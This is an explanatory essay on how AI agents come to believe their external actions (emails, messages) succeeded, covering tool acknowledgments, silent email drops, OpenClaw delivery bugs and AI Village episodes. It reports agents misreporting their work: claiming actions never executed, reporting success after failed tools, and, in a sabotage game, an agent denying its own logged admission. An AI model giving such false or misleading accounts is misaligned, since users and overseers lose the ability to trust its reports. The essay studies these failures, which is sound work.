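# Whether AI agents can verify that their external actions were carried out

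## How an agent comes to believe that its action happened

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, given a goal and a set of software tools, chooses step by step what to do. Some steps only gather information. Others, such as sending an email, updating a customer record, or deleting a file, are external actions, meant to change something outside the agent's own text. The model cannot observe these changes directly. It relies on text returned by other software, and that text can be wrong, missing, or too vague to show whether anything happened.

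An acknowledgment is the reply an agent gets after requesting an action, such as "200 OK" or "message sent". The effect is the requested change itself, which may or may not have occurred in the outside system or reached the recipient. The two usually agree. When they differ, the agent may tell its user that a job is complete when the outside system shows otherwise, a failure that *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls false success. Here, an agent "believes" that its email went out if it reports so or plans its next steps as if it had.

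### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, often called a harness, turns some of that text into action. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The developer's application uses these to run the operation (a database query, a web request, a file write) and puts the output into the next message to the model. The model reads that output and either requests another tool or writes its final answer. It can write that it sent an email even when no tool has sent one.

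OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the harness executes each tool call, appends the output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Nothing in this basic loop checks that the file is on disk, unless the model has already used another tool call to look.

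The result a tool returns can contain very little information. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* requires a tool result to include the identifier of the request it answers but makes the content and the error flag optional, so an empty result with no error flag is valid. If the tool fails, the developer can return the error text and set the flag. In the documentation's example, a weather service fails with an HTTP 500 error, and Claude then tells the user that it could not get the weather. The model's chance of reporting a failure therefore depends on whether the developer wrote code to catch the error and return it.

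### One email from model to reader

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to a supplier. The request passes from the model to the harness, then to a mail service, the supplier's mail server, a mailbox, and finally a person. It can fail at any of these stages, and the agent may give the user the same reply wherever it fails.

An action can fail before any request leaves the harness, because the model never makes the call or the harness never runs it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 recorded runs by 13 agents using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of this happened because the harness gave priority to any line beginning "Final Answer:" and did not cut the model off after an action. If a model wrote an action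 and a final answer together, the episode ended before the action ran. The rates are a poor guide to current agents, because they are specific to that harness and most of the 13 models are old. But they show how an agent can treat an action as done, since the model wrote out the action and then answered as though it had run. A harness can prevent this failure by running every structured tool request before it accepts a final answer.

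A call can also run as written but omit something essential. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, though its tool call contained no attachment. In another case from the paper, an agent booking travel clicked through a website without taking the page snapshots that would have shown it the result. It still reported success, then created two real Google Calendar events for the flights, marked "confirmed". Anyone checking the calendar would take those events as evidence that the flights were booked.

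An error can also be lost because the model misreads it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that always returned something unusable and recorded whether the model said so. When the result was labeled "status: error", the rate of dishonest reports was 0.0%. When it was labeled "status: ok", the rate reached 45.3% for the worst type of failure, a redacted value. These tools fetched data and performed no external actions, so the percentages do not apply to sending email, but the model would plausibly depend on the status label there too. A mail tool that returns "ok" with an empty message identifier puts the model in much the same position.

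*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, distinguishes two failures of this kind. In "action hallucination", the agent claims an action that does not appear in the record of its run. In "outcome hallucination", it claims success despite evidence that the task was not completed. A reviewer with the log can catch action hallucination by looking for the call, and can often catch outcome hallucination by reading the replies. Neither check helps with the next kind of loss, where nothing in the log looks wrong.

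In a silent drop, a platform accepts an action, does not carry it out, and reports no error. Email allows this in some cases. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), a draft revision of the standard for exchanging messages between mail servers, specifies that a server answering "250 OK" to a message accepts responsibility for delivering it or passing it along. If delivery then fails, the server must mail a notice to the sender. But the draft also describes dropping mail without telling the sender as "permitted in practice", though "extremely dangerous", and reserves it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. Filters can identify such messages only by estimation, and an agent's many similar emails from a new address may resemble the messages they are meant to stop.

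Even a proper failure notice may not reach the agent. It goes to the message's return address after the tool has already reported success, and an agent that can send messages but cannot read that inbox will never see it.

Many agents send mail through an intermediary service, which adds another handoff. Nylas, for example, sells an interface that lets applications send mail from their users' existing accounts by passing each request to the user's email provider. Nylas' support page *Message was sent successfully but not received* lists three ways a message can fail to arrive after a "200" response: the sender's provider may accept the request but fail to send the message, the message may bounce, or the recipient's provider may block it.

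Finally, the message can arrive but go unread because it lands in a junk folder, a filter moves it out of the inbox, or the supplier is on holiday. Some mail systems issue delivery notifications, but these only concern the mailbox, and no reply from a mail server can show that the person has seen the message. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. An agent asked to "send the contract" has succeeded, but one asked to "make sure they have seen the contract by Friday" has not.

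### The gap between reply and state

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a tool call as four items, (a, r, S, S′). Here a is the action the agent dispatches, r is the response it gets back, S is the true state of the world before the action, and S′ is the true state afterwards. They call a tool atomic if and only if

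r ≡ (S → S′),

that is, if the response faithfully encodes the change of state. With an atomic tool, reading r is as good as looking at the world. In the contract example, S is the supplier's mailbox without the contract and S′ should be the mailbox with it. A silent drop gives r = "sent" while S′ = S.

The value of r can mislead an agent in either direction. A request may time out after the server has already acted, so that r looks like a failure although the state has changed. An agent that then retries sends the contract twice. A compound action may succeed only in part, such as by reaching three of five recipients, and still return HTTP 200. A silent drop is the extreme case, in which no part of the action succeeds. Another process may have changed the state since the agent last checked it, so that an action that made sense against the old S fails against the new one. A system may also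 apply a change but show it late, because a query reaches a copy of the data that has not yet been updated.

The natural remedy for an unreliable r is a read-back, a separate read-only query made after the action to see whether its effect exists. The agent tests the result against a postcondition, a statement of what must be true if the action was carried out. Mansoor and colleagues write the postcondition as a function C(S′) that equals 1 only when every expected effect is present. For an invoice entry, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount, or a half-written record will pass. They combine such tests with a rule against retrying before checking.

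But the agent never observes S′ directly. A read-back returns another response, which can be wrong in its own ways. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) provides an unintended example. Its simulated office mailbox logs an agent's changes separately, leaving the original messages unchanged, and message reads still use the original data. An agent that re-read a message to confirm its change could therefore find no trace of it, even though the change was in the log and visible to the graders.

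In the same benchmark, the best configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed only 33.5% of 206 email and calendar tasks, even though 99.7% of its 1,170 tool calls completed without an observed failure. Missing tools do not explain the gap, because the pass rate was even lower, at 28.3%, on the 152 tasks left after the researchers removed those with an obvious mismatch between the task and the tools or mailbox supplied. These results come from one run per model, and stronger models have since appeared, but a successful call still does not guarantee a completed task. A call can retrieve the wrong records or do a third of the job, and its response can accurately report that result. In that case, r matches the change from S to S′, but S′ is not what the user asked for.

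### The two generals problem

A story about two generals, known to computer scientists since the 1970s, partly answers whether enough confirmations could remove the doubt altogether. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture on any trip. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

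General A sends "attack at dawn". He cannot tell whether it arrived, so he needs a confirmation from General B. B sends one, but B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A will not move without it. So B needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on. The proof that this never ends goes by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

1. With zero messages delivered, B has not heard of the plan, so a guaranteed joint attack is impossible.
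2. Suppose k delivered messages are not enough, and suppose that some scheme works with k + 1.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether that message arrived.
4. The scheme guarantees that if one general attacks, both do. So the receiver must attack even if the last message is lost.
5. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough after all. This contradicts step 2.

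No finite number of messages will do, and this remains true on a night when every messenger happens to get through.

The result rules out certainty shared by both sides. The generals would need what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, which means that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that communication cannot produce common knowledge in any system where delivery is not guaranteed.

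When B's confirmation reaches A, A knows that B received the message. The messengers in the story can get lost or captured, but they do not forge letters, so B could not have sent a genuine confirmation unless the original had arrived. Most external actions require only that one level of knowledge. An agent that emails a contract and gets back a genuine reply discussing clause 4 has proof of delivery, and for most purposes it doesn't matter whether the supplier knows that the agent knows. The impossibility matters when each side's action is safe only if the other side acts too, as when a buyer will release payment only if the seller releases the goods at the same moment.

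But if A's messenger does not come back, A cannot tell whether B got the message, because the enemy may have caught the messenger on the way out or on the way home. An agent waiting on an unanswered email is in the same position, except that the supplier may also have read the email and not replied.

Halpern and Moses define a processor as knowing a fact exactly when the fact holds in every situation that the processor cannot tell apart from its present one. By this definition, an agent that has just read "message sent" knows that the message arrived only if there is no possible history in which it reads those words and the message is lost. If the platform can drop messages silently, such a history exists. The acknowledgment can then make delivery more or less probable, but it cannot give the agent knowledge that the message arrived.

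### The end-to-end argument

If a reply from the recipient is much stronger evidence than a reply from the platform, it matters where in a system the check happens. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, the classic 1984 paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark, argues that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the application at the end points. The communication system in between can offer an incomplete version, which may improve performance but cannot replace the check at the ends.

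"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses the example of moving a file from computer A to computer B without damage. The disk at A may return bad data, or software on either machine may make a mistake while copying. A processor or memory chip may have a passing fault, the network may lose or alter a packet, and either machine may crash partway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the network errors, so the program would still need to check the result. After the transfer, the program at B reads the file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The program treats the transfer as complete only if the two match. This one check covers all of these faults and any that nobody thought of.

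MIT had recently run into this problem on one of its networks. The network verified a checksum on each hop between gateways, and programmers took that to mean that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted the source files of an operating system that passed through it repeatedly. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings. Every hop had passed its checksum, but the programmers had wrongly treated those local checks as confirmation that data crossed the whole path intact. An agent makes the same mistake when it takes a "200" from Nylas to mean that an email was delivered.

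Saltzer and colleagues apply the argument to acknowledgments. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a special packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the target computer. This packet was never very helpful to applications, because many things could go wrong between the message's arrival and the completion of the requested action. Only the target application can provide the acknowledgment a sender wants, which the paper gives as "I did it", or "I didn't."

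The paper notes, about a storage system its authors were building, that read requests are easier to confirm than write requests. When a program asks for a stored value, receiving the value is all the acknowledgment it needs. When it asks to store something, the reply is only a report of an effect elsewhere. An agent can therefore get equally tidy results from looking up the weather and sending an email, even though the email result is much weaker evidence that the request was carried out.

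An end-to-end check needs some cooperation from the receiving system, where the agent's developer usually controls nothing. The file-transfer program has a part running on computer B, but the supplier's mailbox has no such part. Retrying is also harmless for a file, because a second copy overwrites the first, but not for a payment or an email. If the checksum from B gets lost on its way back, A spends some time repeating a transfer that had already worked. An agent that resends an invoice because the confirmation was lost may bill the customer twice.

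### How much an "ok" is worth

Most checks available to an agent fall short of proof, so it helps to quantify how reliable they are. In a hypothetical example, a platform fails to deliver 5% of emails. It returns "ok" for every email it delivers and for 90% of those it doesn't. It returns an error for the other 10% of undelivered emails.

Before seeing any reply, the agent should put the chance of a drop at 5%. After reading "ok", Bayes' rule gives

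P(drop | ok) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.045 / 0.995 ≈ 4.5%.

The acknowledgment has lowered the agent's doubt by only about half a percentage point, because the agent would very probably have seen the same "ok" whether or not the action had happened.

This example adds an independent read-back, perhaps a query to a test mailbox copied on the message. The read-back finds 95% of delivered emails and misses the rest because of delays or search faults. It wrongly reports 1% of dropped emails as delivered, for example by matching an older message with the same subject line. For 100,000 emails, the counts are as follows.

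| What the agent has seen | Delivered | Dropped | Chance of a drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing yet | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5% |
| "ok" | 95,000 | 4,500 | about 4.5% |
| "ok", then the read-back finds the email | 90,250 | 45 | about 0.05% |
| "ok", then the read-back misses it | 4,750 | 4,455 | about 48% |

Finding the email in a search is strong evidence that it was delivered. This result is 95 times as likely for a delivered email as for a dropped one, and it cuts the chance of a drop about ninetyfold. Failing to find the email is about 20 times as likely if it was dropped. But drops are rare, so even a search that misses only 5% of delivered emails produces slightly more false alarms than there are real drops. After one failed search, the chance that the email was dropped is close to 50%.

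The check helps only if it is independent of the platform's acknowledgment. If the agent instead checks the platform's own "Sent" folder, and the platform files a copy there whenever it returns "ok", the folder will contain the email whether or not it was delivered. The copy adds no information beyond the "ok", so the chance of a drop stays at 4.5%.

Repeated checks can also share errors. If the second check's errors were independent of the first's, a second miss would raise the probability that the action was dropped from 48% to about 95%. But if the first check missed because the index was slow to update, a query one second later will probably miss for the same reason and add almost no evidence, so waiting before checking again is more useful than checking often.

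Better error reporting would also help. If the platform returned "ok" for only 10% of the emails it dropped, an "ok" would lower the chance that an email was dropped to about 0.5%, even without a read-back.

The agent should decide whether to resend an email that the read-back misses by weighing the harm of a duplicate against the harm of a lost email. If it resends all 9,205 missed emails, 4,750 recipients get a duplicate. Duplicates hardly matter for a newsletter but would do serious harm with bank transfers. An idempotency key, a label that lets a server apply repeated copies of a request only once, makes resending much safer where the server supports it. Without that support, the agent should report after a single miss that it does not know whether the email arrived.

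## Messages recorded as sent that never arrived: OpenClaw and email services

The 5% drop rate in that example is hypothetical, and platforms rarely publish their real rates. Some document how they lose messages while reporting success. OpenClaw, an assistant program, lost WhatsApp replies because of faults in its own software, while the email service AgentMail discards certain messages on purpose. The two cases look much the same to an agent, but the evidence that would reveal the loss is in different places.

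### Replies that never reached the group

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Discord. A background program, the Gateway, holds the connections to these services. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, OpenClaw routes an incoming message and checks for duplicates before the agent runs. It then sends the reply to the chat service, splitting it into pieces if the service limits message length. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp using Baileys, an open-source library that works through WhatsApp Web.

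In *Phantom Delivery*, the blogger Wu Long describes two bug reports from March 2026, 49225 and 49223, about messages that never reached WhatsApp groups although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. In 49225, the agent's emoji reactions appeared in the group but its text replies did not. The session transcript showed the replies exactly as it would have if they had arrived.

Wu Long blames the fact that OpenClaw wrote each reply into the transcript as soon as the model produced it, and only then passed it to the code that connects to WhatsApp. That code handled reactions and text separately, so text could fail while reactions still worked. An operator investigating the problem would have found an authorized group, a live connection (as the reactions showed), a sensible answer and a complete transcript.

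This agent had less information than the one emailing a contract, which at least got a response to read. It did not call a tool to send its message. The software handled the sending after the agent wrote its answer, so the agent received no acknowledgment, true or false. Its next turn would probably start from the same transcript, which includes that answer. If someone in the group then asked why it had ignored them, it could reasonably insist that it had already replied.

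OpenClaw (2026) fixed this at the end of April, in version 2026.4.29. The software now waits for Baileys to return a message identifier before it marks an automatic reply as delivered, so that transcript text and reactions "no longer make failed group replies look sent". The release note does not explain why the texts failed. The fix corrects the record of a failed send but may not help the send succeed. The same release repaired a similar fault in Google Meet, where an agent could appear to have spoken in a call it had failed to join.

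OpenClaw's manual page *WhatsApp* now warns that the transcript records what the agent generated and doesn't show whether it was delivered. It gives a similar warning about the "ack reaction", an emoji that the Gateway can attach to an incoming message as soon as the message is accepted, before the model starts answering. The reaction shows only that the connection worked at that moment. To find out what happened to the reply, an operator has to search the Gateway's logs for a line such as "auto-reply was not accepted by WhatsApp provider". The agent won't see that line unless someone has given it access to the logs.

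A message identifier is better evidence than a transcript, but it is only an acknowledgment. By default, OpenClaw sends WhatsApp text in pieces of up to 4,000 characters, and it counts the whole reply as sent once it has one identifier. WhatsApp can also accept a message and then fail to deliver it. *Troubleshoot WhatsApp Delivery Failures by Error Code*, a customer guide from the messaging company Sent, includes a code for messages that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, accepted and later reported as undeliverable. OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp by a different route, but an identifier issued when a message is sent still cannot show whether delivery failed later.

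### A message the second agent chose not to post

In report 49223, agent A tells agent B to post "hello" in a WhatsApp group. B mistakes the request for routine chatter between agents and answers with a code word that means "skip this reply". B posts nothing, and A never finds out.

OpenClaw's *session tool* explains that once B has finished its task, the two agents can keep answering each other, by default for up to five turns, and either can end the exchange by replying with only the code word. In the bug, B replied to the original request with the code word. Wu Long reports that the message got through when the user worded the request more firmly, telling B to post a normal human message now and not to return any of the codes for silence. Since only the wording had changed, the WhatsApp connection must have been working, and the fault lay in B's decision.

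A's tool result would not have helped much. The "ok" status correctly showed that B's run had ended without an error, but the same documentation warns that it does not guarantee delivery of the announcement that follows the run. The useful evidence was in B's transcript, which contained the code word instead of a message. A could have read that transcript with OpenClaw's session history tool if its permissions allowed it. Checking the transcript would have given the right answer in 49223, although the transcript in 49225 misled everyone.

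OpenClaw's messaging notes for its August release, *v2026.8.1* (2026), list no fix under that number, though one of the listed repairs to messages between agents may cover it.

### Repairs that followed

Operators can also set OpenClaw so that a reply appears in the chat only if the agent calls a message tool. According to OpenClaw's *mention gating and history*, when a model wrote a full answer but did not call the tool, the group could see a typing indicator and then nothing, while the log recorded "dispatch complete" with zero replies. OpenClaw now retries once, asking the model to send the same answer through the tool. If that fails too, it posts a short notice that it generated a reply but could not deliver it, so the user knows to ask again.

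*Phantom Delivery* proposes marking each message in a transcript as produced, dispatched, confirmed or failed. OpenClaw's August release moved partly in this direction. When a send times out without a confirmed result, OpenClaw keeps the outcome marked as uncertain and can warn the user at the next contact. Resending without checking might create a duplicate. The emoji that show an agent's progress in WhatsApp work the same way. If the software cannot confirm delivery, it removes the emoji and shows neither a success nor a failure sign.

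The August list of bug fixes suggests that delivery reporting can fail in many ways. The command line had reported failed sends as successful. Busy Gateways had silently dropped queued replies. In one case, the software had treated routing identifiers as delivery receipts, which is close to the mistake in 49225, because a message has a route whether or not it is delivered. Another fix removed warnings of uncertain delivery from messages that had arrived. According to the notes, each chat service still controls what it can confirm after OpenClaw hands over a message.

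The same problem can affect messages sent to an agent. Wu Long's *The Message That Got Blue Ticks But Never Arrived* describes messages that WhatsApp showed as delivered and read although the agent never received them. Users had reported this at least five times, and each time an automatic process closed the report for inactivity without a fix.

### Email that AgentMail accepts and discards

AgentMail provides email inboxes for AI agents. Its *Why are my emails not showing up?* explains that AgentMail's servers accept an incoming email before checking it, so the sending server reports a successful delivery. If the email then fails a virus scan or certain checks on its sender, AgentMail discards it without a bounce, and "no message is created and no event is sent".

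The sender checks use three standards. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM is a cryptographic signature that authenticates a domain's mail. DMARC tests whether at least one of these passed for the domain in the From line. The domain's owner publishes a DMARC policy to ask receivers to take no special action on messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine"), or refuse them ("reject"). AgentMail discards messages that fail under either "quarantine" or "reject".

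| Sender's domain | What AgentMail does | What the sending server sees |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC passes | Delivers the email | Accepted |
| No SPF, DKIM or DMARC records | Delivers it, labeled "unauthenticated" | Accepted |
| DMARC fails, policy "none" | Delivers it, labeled "unauthenticated" | Accepted |
| DMARC fails, policy "quarantine" or "reject" | Discards it | Accepted |

Because the acknowledgment is the same in every row of the table, it doesn't indicate which row applies. Oddly, careful domain owners can also fare worse under these rules. Mail from a domain that publishes nothing gets through with a label, but if an owner asks for strict treatment of forgeries and then forgets to register a new mail service, everything that service sends to AgentMail is lost.

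Suppose a purchasing agent at buyer.example orders parts from a supplier's sales agent, which has an AgentMail inbox. The buyer's DMARC policy is "reject". The buyer's IT staff have connected the purchasing agent to a new sending service but have not added the service to the domain's records.

1. The purchasing agent calls its email tool, and the sending service returns "200" with a message identifier.
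2. The service transfers the order to AgentMail's mail server. The server answers "250 OK", and the service logs the order as delivered.
3. The checks run. SPF and DKIM may even pass for the sending service's own domain, but neither passes for buyer.example, so DMARC fails.
4. AgentMail finds the policy "reject" and discards the order.
5. The sales agent is waiting for an event to start work, and no event comes.

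The buyer's log now shows the order as delivered, but it never reached the supplier's inbox. A reminder from the same address would fail the same check. If the sales agent writes first to ask where the order is, that email arrives normally and gives the purchasing agent much better evidence of whether the order arrived than its own delivery log does. But the purchasing agent's reply disappears just as the order did. The two agents can't resolve this by email until someone corrects the buyer's records.

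The purchasing agent could have caught this in advance by sending one test email to an outside mailbox that displays authentication results, because the fault is in the domain's setup and affects every message. AgentMail recommends a similar check, looking up the sender's public records, but only when "a sender reports that their email never arrived", and a sender whose log shows a delivery has little reason to report a problem.

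Forwarded mail can fail DMARC even when the sender's domain is set up correctly, because the forwarding server is not on that domain's list. AgentMail makes allowances for mail forwarded through google.com, microsoft.com, outlook.com and icloud.com if the forwarder has added a valid seal authenticating the original message. If the supplier forwards mail from its orders address through another service, a buyer's orders from a strict domain can disappear.

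### Reasons for discarding mail silently

AgentMail discards this mail to protect its customers' agents from forged senders, phishing and spam. Nobody tells the sender, mainly because a forger can choose the return address. Suppose 1,000 emails fail DMARC and 990 of them are forgeries. If AgentMail bounced them all, ten notices would go to honest senders with a configuration problem, and up to 990 would go to people whose addresses the forgers had used.

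The mail standard allows for this. RFC 5321, the 2008 text that Klensin's draft revises, has the same basic rules on accepted mail. It forbids a server to lose such mail for frivolous reasons, such as a later crash or a predictable shortage of resources. But for hostile content, the default is to send no failure notice unless the receiving site is confident that the notice will be useful to its recipient. A failed DMARC check alone probably doesn't make fraud certain enough to justify a silent drop under the standard, because it shows only that an email came by a route its domain's owner had not authorized. This is true of forgeries and also of the purchasing agent's order.

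A mail server can avoid the choice between bouncing and silence by refusing the email during the transfer, before it answers "250 OK". The refusal goes to the connected server, which in the example is the buyer's sending service. That service would learn of the problem at once and could tell the agent. If the email is forged, the refusal usually goes to the forger's server and the person whose address was forged hears nothing, although an intermediate server relaying the email may send a bounce of its own. RFC 7489, the 2015 specification of DMARC, discusses both refusal and silent discard, and notes that silent discard hinders debugging because it means programming the server to give a false result. AgentMail might find refusal hard to arrange because Amazon's email service receives its mail and computes the verdicts, and AgentMail acts on them afterwards.

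A forger whose email is refused learns that the attempt failed. This matters for filters based on an email's wording, since a spammer could vary the text until some version got through. Some systems disguise access refusals as "not found" to avoid giving information away. A DMARC refusal reveals much less, because anyone can look up a domain's policy, forgers already know that they lack authorization, and AgentMail publishes its rule. An honest sender loses an order when an email that fails this check is dropped silently, and the silence keeps very little from the forger.

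The platform could also inform the recipient without telling the sender anything. When AgentMail delivers mail as unauthenticated, it already issues a separate event to those of its customers whose access keys permit it. A similar event for discarded mail, giving only the claimed sender and the time, would let the supplier notice that a regular customer's orders kept failing to arrive.

### An outbound block that returns an error

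Nylas can return a "200" for an email that is later lost in one of several ways, but it is much more explicit about mail that it blocks itself. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* describes rules that customers can set to limit what their agents send, for example to keep them from writing to a competitor. Nylas applies the rules before it submits an email to the provider. If a blocking rule matches, it returns HTTP 403, delivers nothing and stores no sent copy. In Mansoor and colleagues' terms, S′ = S and r reports this. The agent can therefore read the error and tell its user, and models report failures more honestly when the error is this plain.

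The agent still has to interpret the error correctly. A rule can match any recipient, including a BCC recipient, and one match blocks the email for everyone. An agent that read the 403 as applying only to the blocked address would wrongly conclude that the other recipients had received the message.

Nylas can more easily be open about errors because it is answering its own customer over an authenticated connection, so no third party can get the error by mistake. AgentMail has to deal with mail from strangers, some of whom lie about who they are. The difference between the two policies therefore reflects where in a message's path each company makes its decision more than how candid each company is.

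Nylas' rules can also make a sent email look unsent. A rule that doesn't block an email can still archive the stored copy, move it to another folder or put it in the trash after the email has gone out. An agent that looks for the email in its Sent folder will then find nothing and may send it again.

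## The AI Village agent that wrongly concluded it had never replied

An agent that cannot find a message it sent may decide that it never sent it, even if no mailbox rule has moved it. On 27 November 2025, a model in a public experiment called the AI Village replied to a comment on its blog, became convinced that it had imagined the reply, and posted another. This is the reverse of false success, because the action had worked but the agent came to believe that it hadn't.

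The Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, began in April 2025 with four agents. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports 27 agents working eight hours a day. The organizers give them a goal, such as running a shop or reducing global poverty, and anyone can watch. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they share a group chat.

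The agents run in the usual loop, and each click or keystroke returns a screenshot. According to *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), the system prompts the agent every 40 actions to choose what to add to a memory file. A new session then starts with those notes but without most of the detail behind them. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them.

### The morning of 27 November

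That week the agents were supposed to be writing blogs on Substack. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, had published a post about the Village's struggles with a YAML configuration file. Zack M. Davis, who recounts the episode in *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), left a comment asking whether the model's training to follow instructions made it too "gullible" for long tasks among other agents.

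Opus replied to him the following morning and mentioned the exchange in the group chat at 10:29. It had already lost track of other replies that morning and answered some comments on an earlier post a second time.

At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a slightly older model, said it would answer the question Davis had left on "my Substack", but the comment was on Opus's blog. According to Davis, the Claude models in the Village seem bad at telling one another apart, so one may read that "Claude" did something and think it did that itself. Sonnet searched all four of its own posts, didn't find the comment, and at 10:54 posted a message headed "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED", warning the others that agents can sincerely believe they have completed tasks they never carried out.

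Three minutes later, Opus wrote that it might have hallucinated its reply. At 10:58 it spotted the flaw in Sonnet's report, noting that the comment "would have been on MY YAML post, not theirs", but it went to look anyway. Substack showed a comment icon with a "1" beside it, but clicking the icon opened a blank comment form instead of showing the existing comment. Opus took the form's placeholder text, "Leave a reply...", as evidence that it had never replied, and called this "a confirmed hallucination / false completion".

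Opus told the other agents and replied to Davis again. When it tried to view this new reply, it realized it had misunderstood the page. It then opened the post and found both replies, 34 minutes apart.

Even then, Opus didn't fully correct the story. It published an essay, "The Gullibility Problem", which repeated that it had hallucinated the first reply and then mentioned finding an earlier one that it didn't remember writing. After a reader pointed out that it hadn't hallucinated, Opus told the group at 12:01 p.m. that it had made "a false-NEGATIVE, not a false-positive".

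### Why Opus doubted a correct record

A language model's weights do not change while it is in use, so Opus could know about its earlier reply only from its current prompt and its notes. A note saying "replied to Davis" doesn't show whether the agent wrote it after seeing the reply on the page or only after clicking a button. Kozobarich finds that the Village's agents tend to record their conclusions in their notes but leave out their doubts and reasoning. In a later session, an agent may then read "I verified before reporting" and treat the matter as closed, even though the check was incomplete.

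Shortening the notes can also change what they mean. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* describes how the model Gemini 3.1 listed some discussion threads to avoid because the agents there were repeating themselves. When it later compressed its memory, it turned this sensible note into a warning about threats to its sanity.

In November, the record was correct, and Opus gave it too little weight. Sonnet's message cited Opus's 10:46 report that it had responded. But Opus had some reason for caution, since agents in the Village do report things that never happened. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once said that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages for its online shop on Instagram and Google, and a fan wrote to tell it that none of this was true. Because agents make such false reports, an agent in the Village should check its notes against the outside world when it can.

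Sonnet's search, however, was not evidence that Opus had never replied, because Sonnet searched its own blog and would have found nothing there even if Opus had replied on Opus's blog. Davis argues that Opus was gullible to believe Sonnet's report. That seems to explain why Opus began to doubt that it had replied, but Opus noticed the error in the report within minutes. The blank form convinced Opus that it had never replied, probably because Opus was by then looking for signs of a hallucination.

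Like Sonnet's search, the form would have looked the same whether or not a reply existed. Only the "1" beside the icon was informative, and it suggested that there was a reply. Opus took the search as evidence that it had not replied and the form as confirmation, although neither showed whether a reply existed. Checking the same view on a comment that it knew had a reply would have exposed the problem immediately. Opus effectively did this by accident when it went to look at its second reply, after it had already posted the duplicate.

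A confident agent can also prevail over a correct record that everyone can access. In a later game in the Village, a die roll secretly made some agents saboteurs for the day. Kozobarich recounts that Sonnet 4.5 admitted in a routine progress update that it was one. When Opus 4.5 noticed, Sonnet denied having said so. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the time-stamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing private memory with public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologized for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in the accurate record.

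The agents can also hold on to a false belief after being correctly told that it is wrong. In another case from Kozobarich, they hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When the human organizers told them that the document did not exist, they took this as gaslighting. The long search recorded in their logs was not evidence that the document existed.

### Messages that Opus did not recognize

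In August 2026, Opus 4.5 found messages it had sent and doubted that it had written them. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a spectator, floomf2653, reconstructs the episode from the Village's recordings. Opus 4.6 had borrowed mana, the currency of the prediction market site Manifold Markets, and the loan was nearly due. On 6 August, Opus 4.5 was exchanging messages about the loan with several Manifold users when someone broke into Opus 4.6's account and transferred most of the mana out.

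One of these users then asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to the creditor. Opus 4.5 relayed the request to the group chat and to another user, aydi. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message. Opus 4.5 passed the refusal to two of the users but not to aydi, so its conversation with aydi showed only the request.

The next morning, Opus 4.5 read the conversation with aydi and thought, "I don't remember sending those specific messages." It wondered whether someone had hacked it. By then, the agents believed that Opus 4.6 was under attack. GLM-5.2, a model whose job in that round was to look after the agents' well-being, had warned the group of "a coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" against Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 had edited its own memory to say "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". A message in which Opus 4.5 itself passed on the creditor's demand didn't fit this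 belief, so it seemed to come from an attacker. GLM-5.2 agreed that someone had impersonated Opus 4.5, and a blog post that three of the agents drafted listed the impersonation as another part of the attack.

The suspicion had some basis, since someone had broken into a colleague's account the day before. floomf2653 blames the pressure-campaign story for the confusion, which fits the order of events, though the missing refusal alone might have caused it. Either way, the recordings show Opus 4.5 sending the messages.

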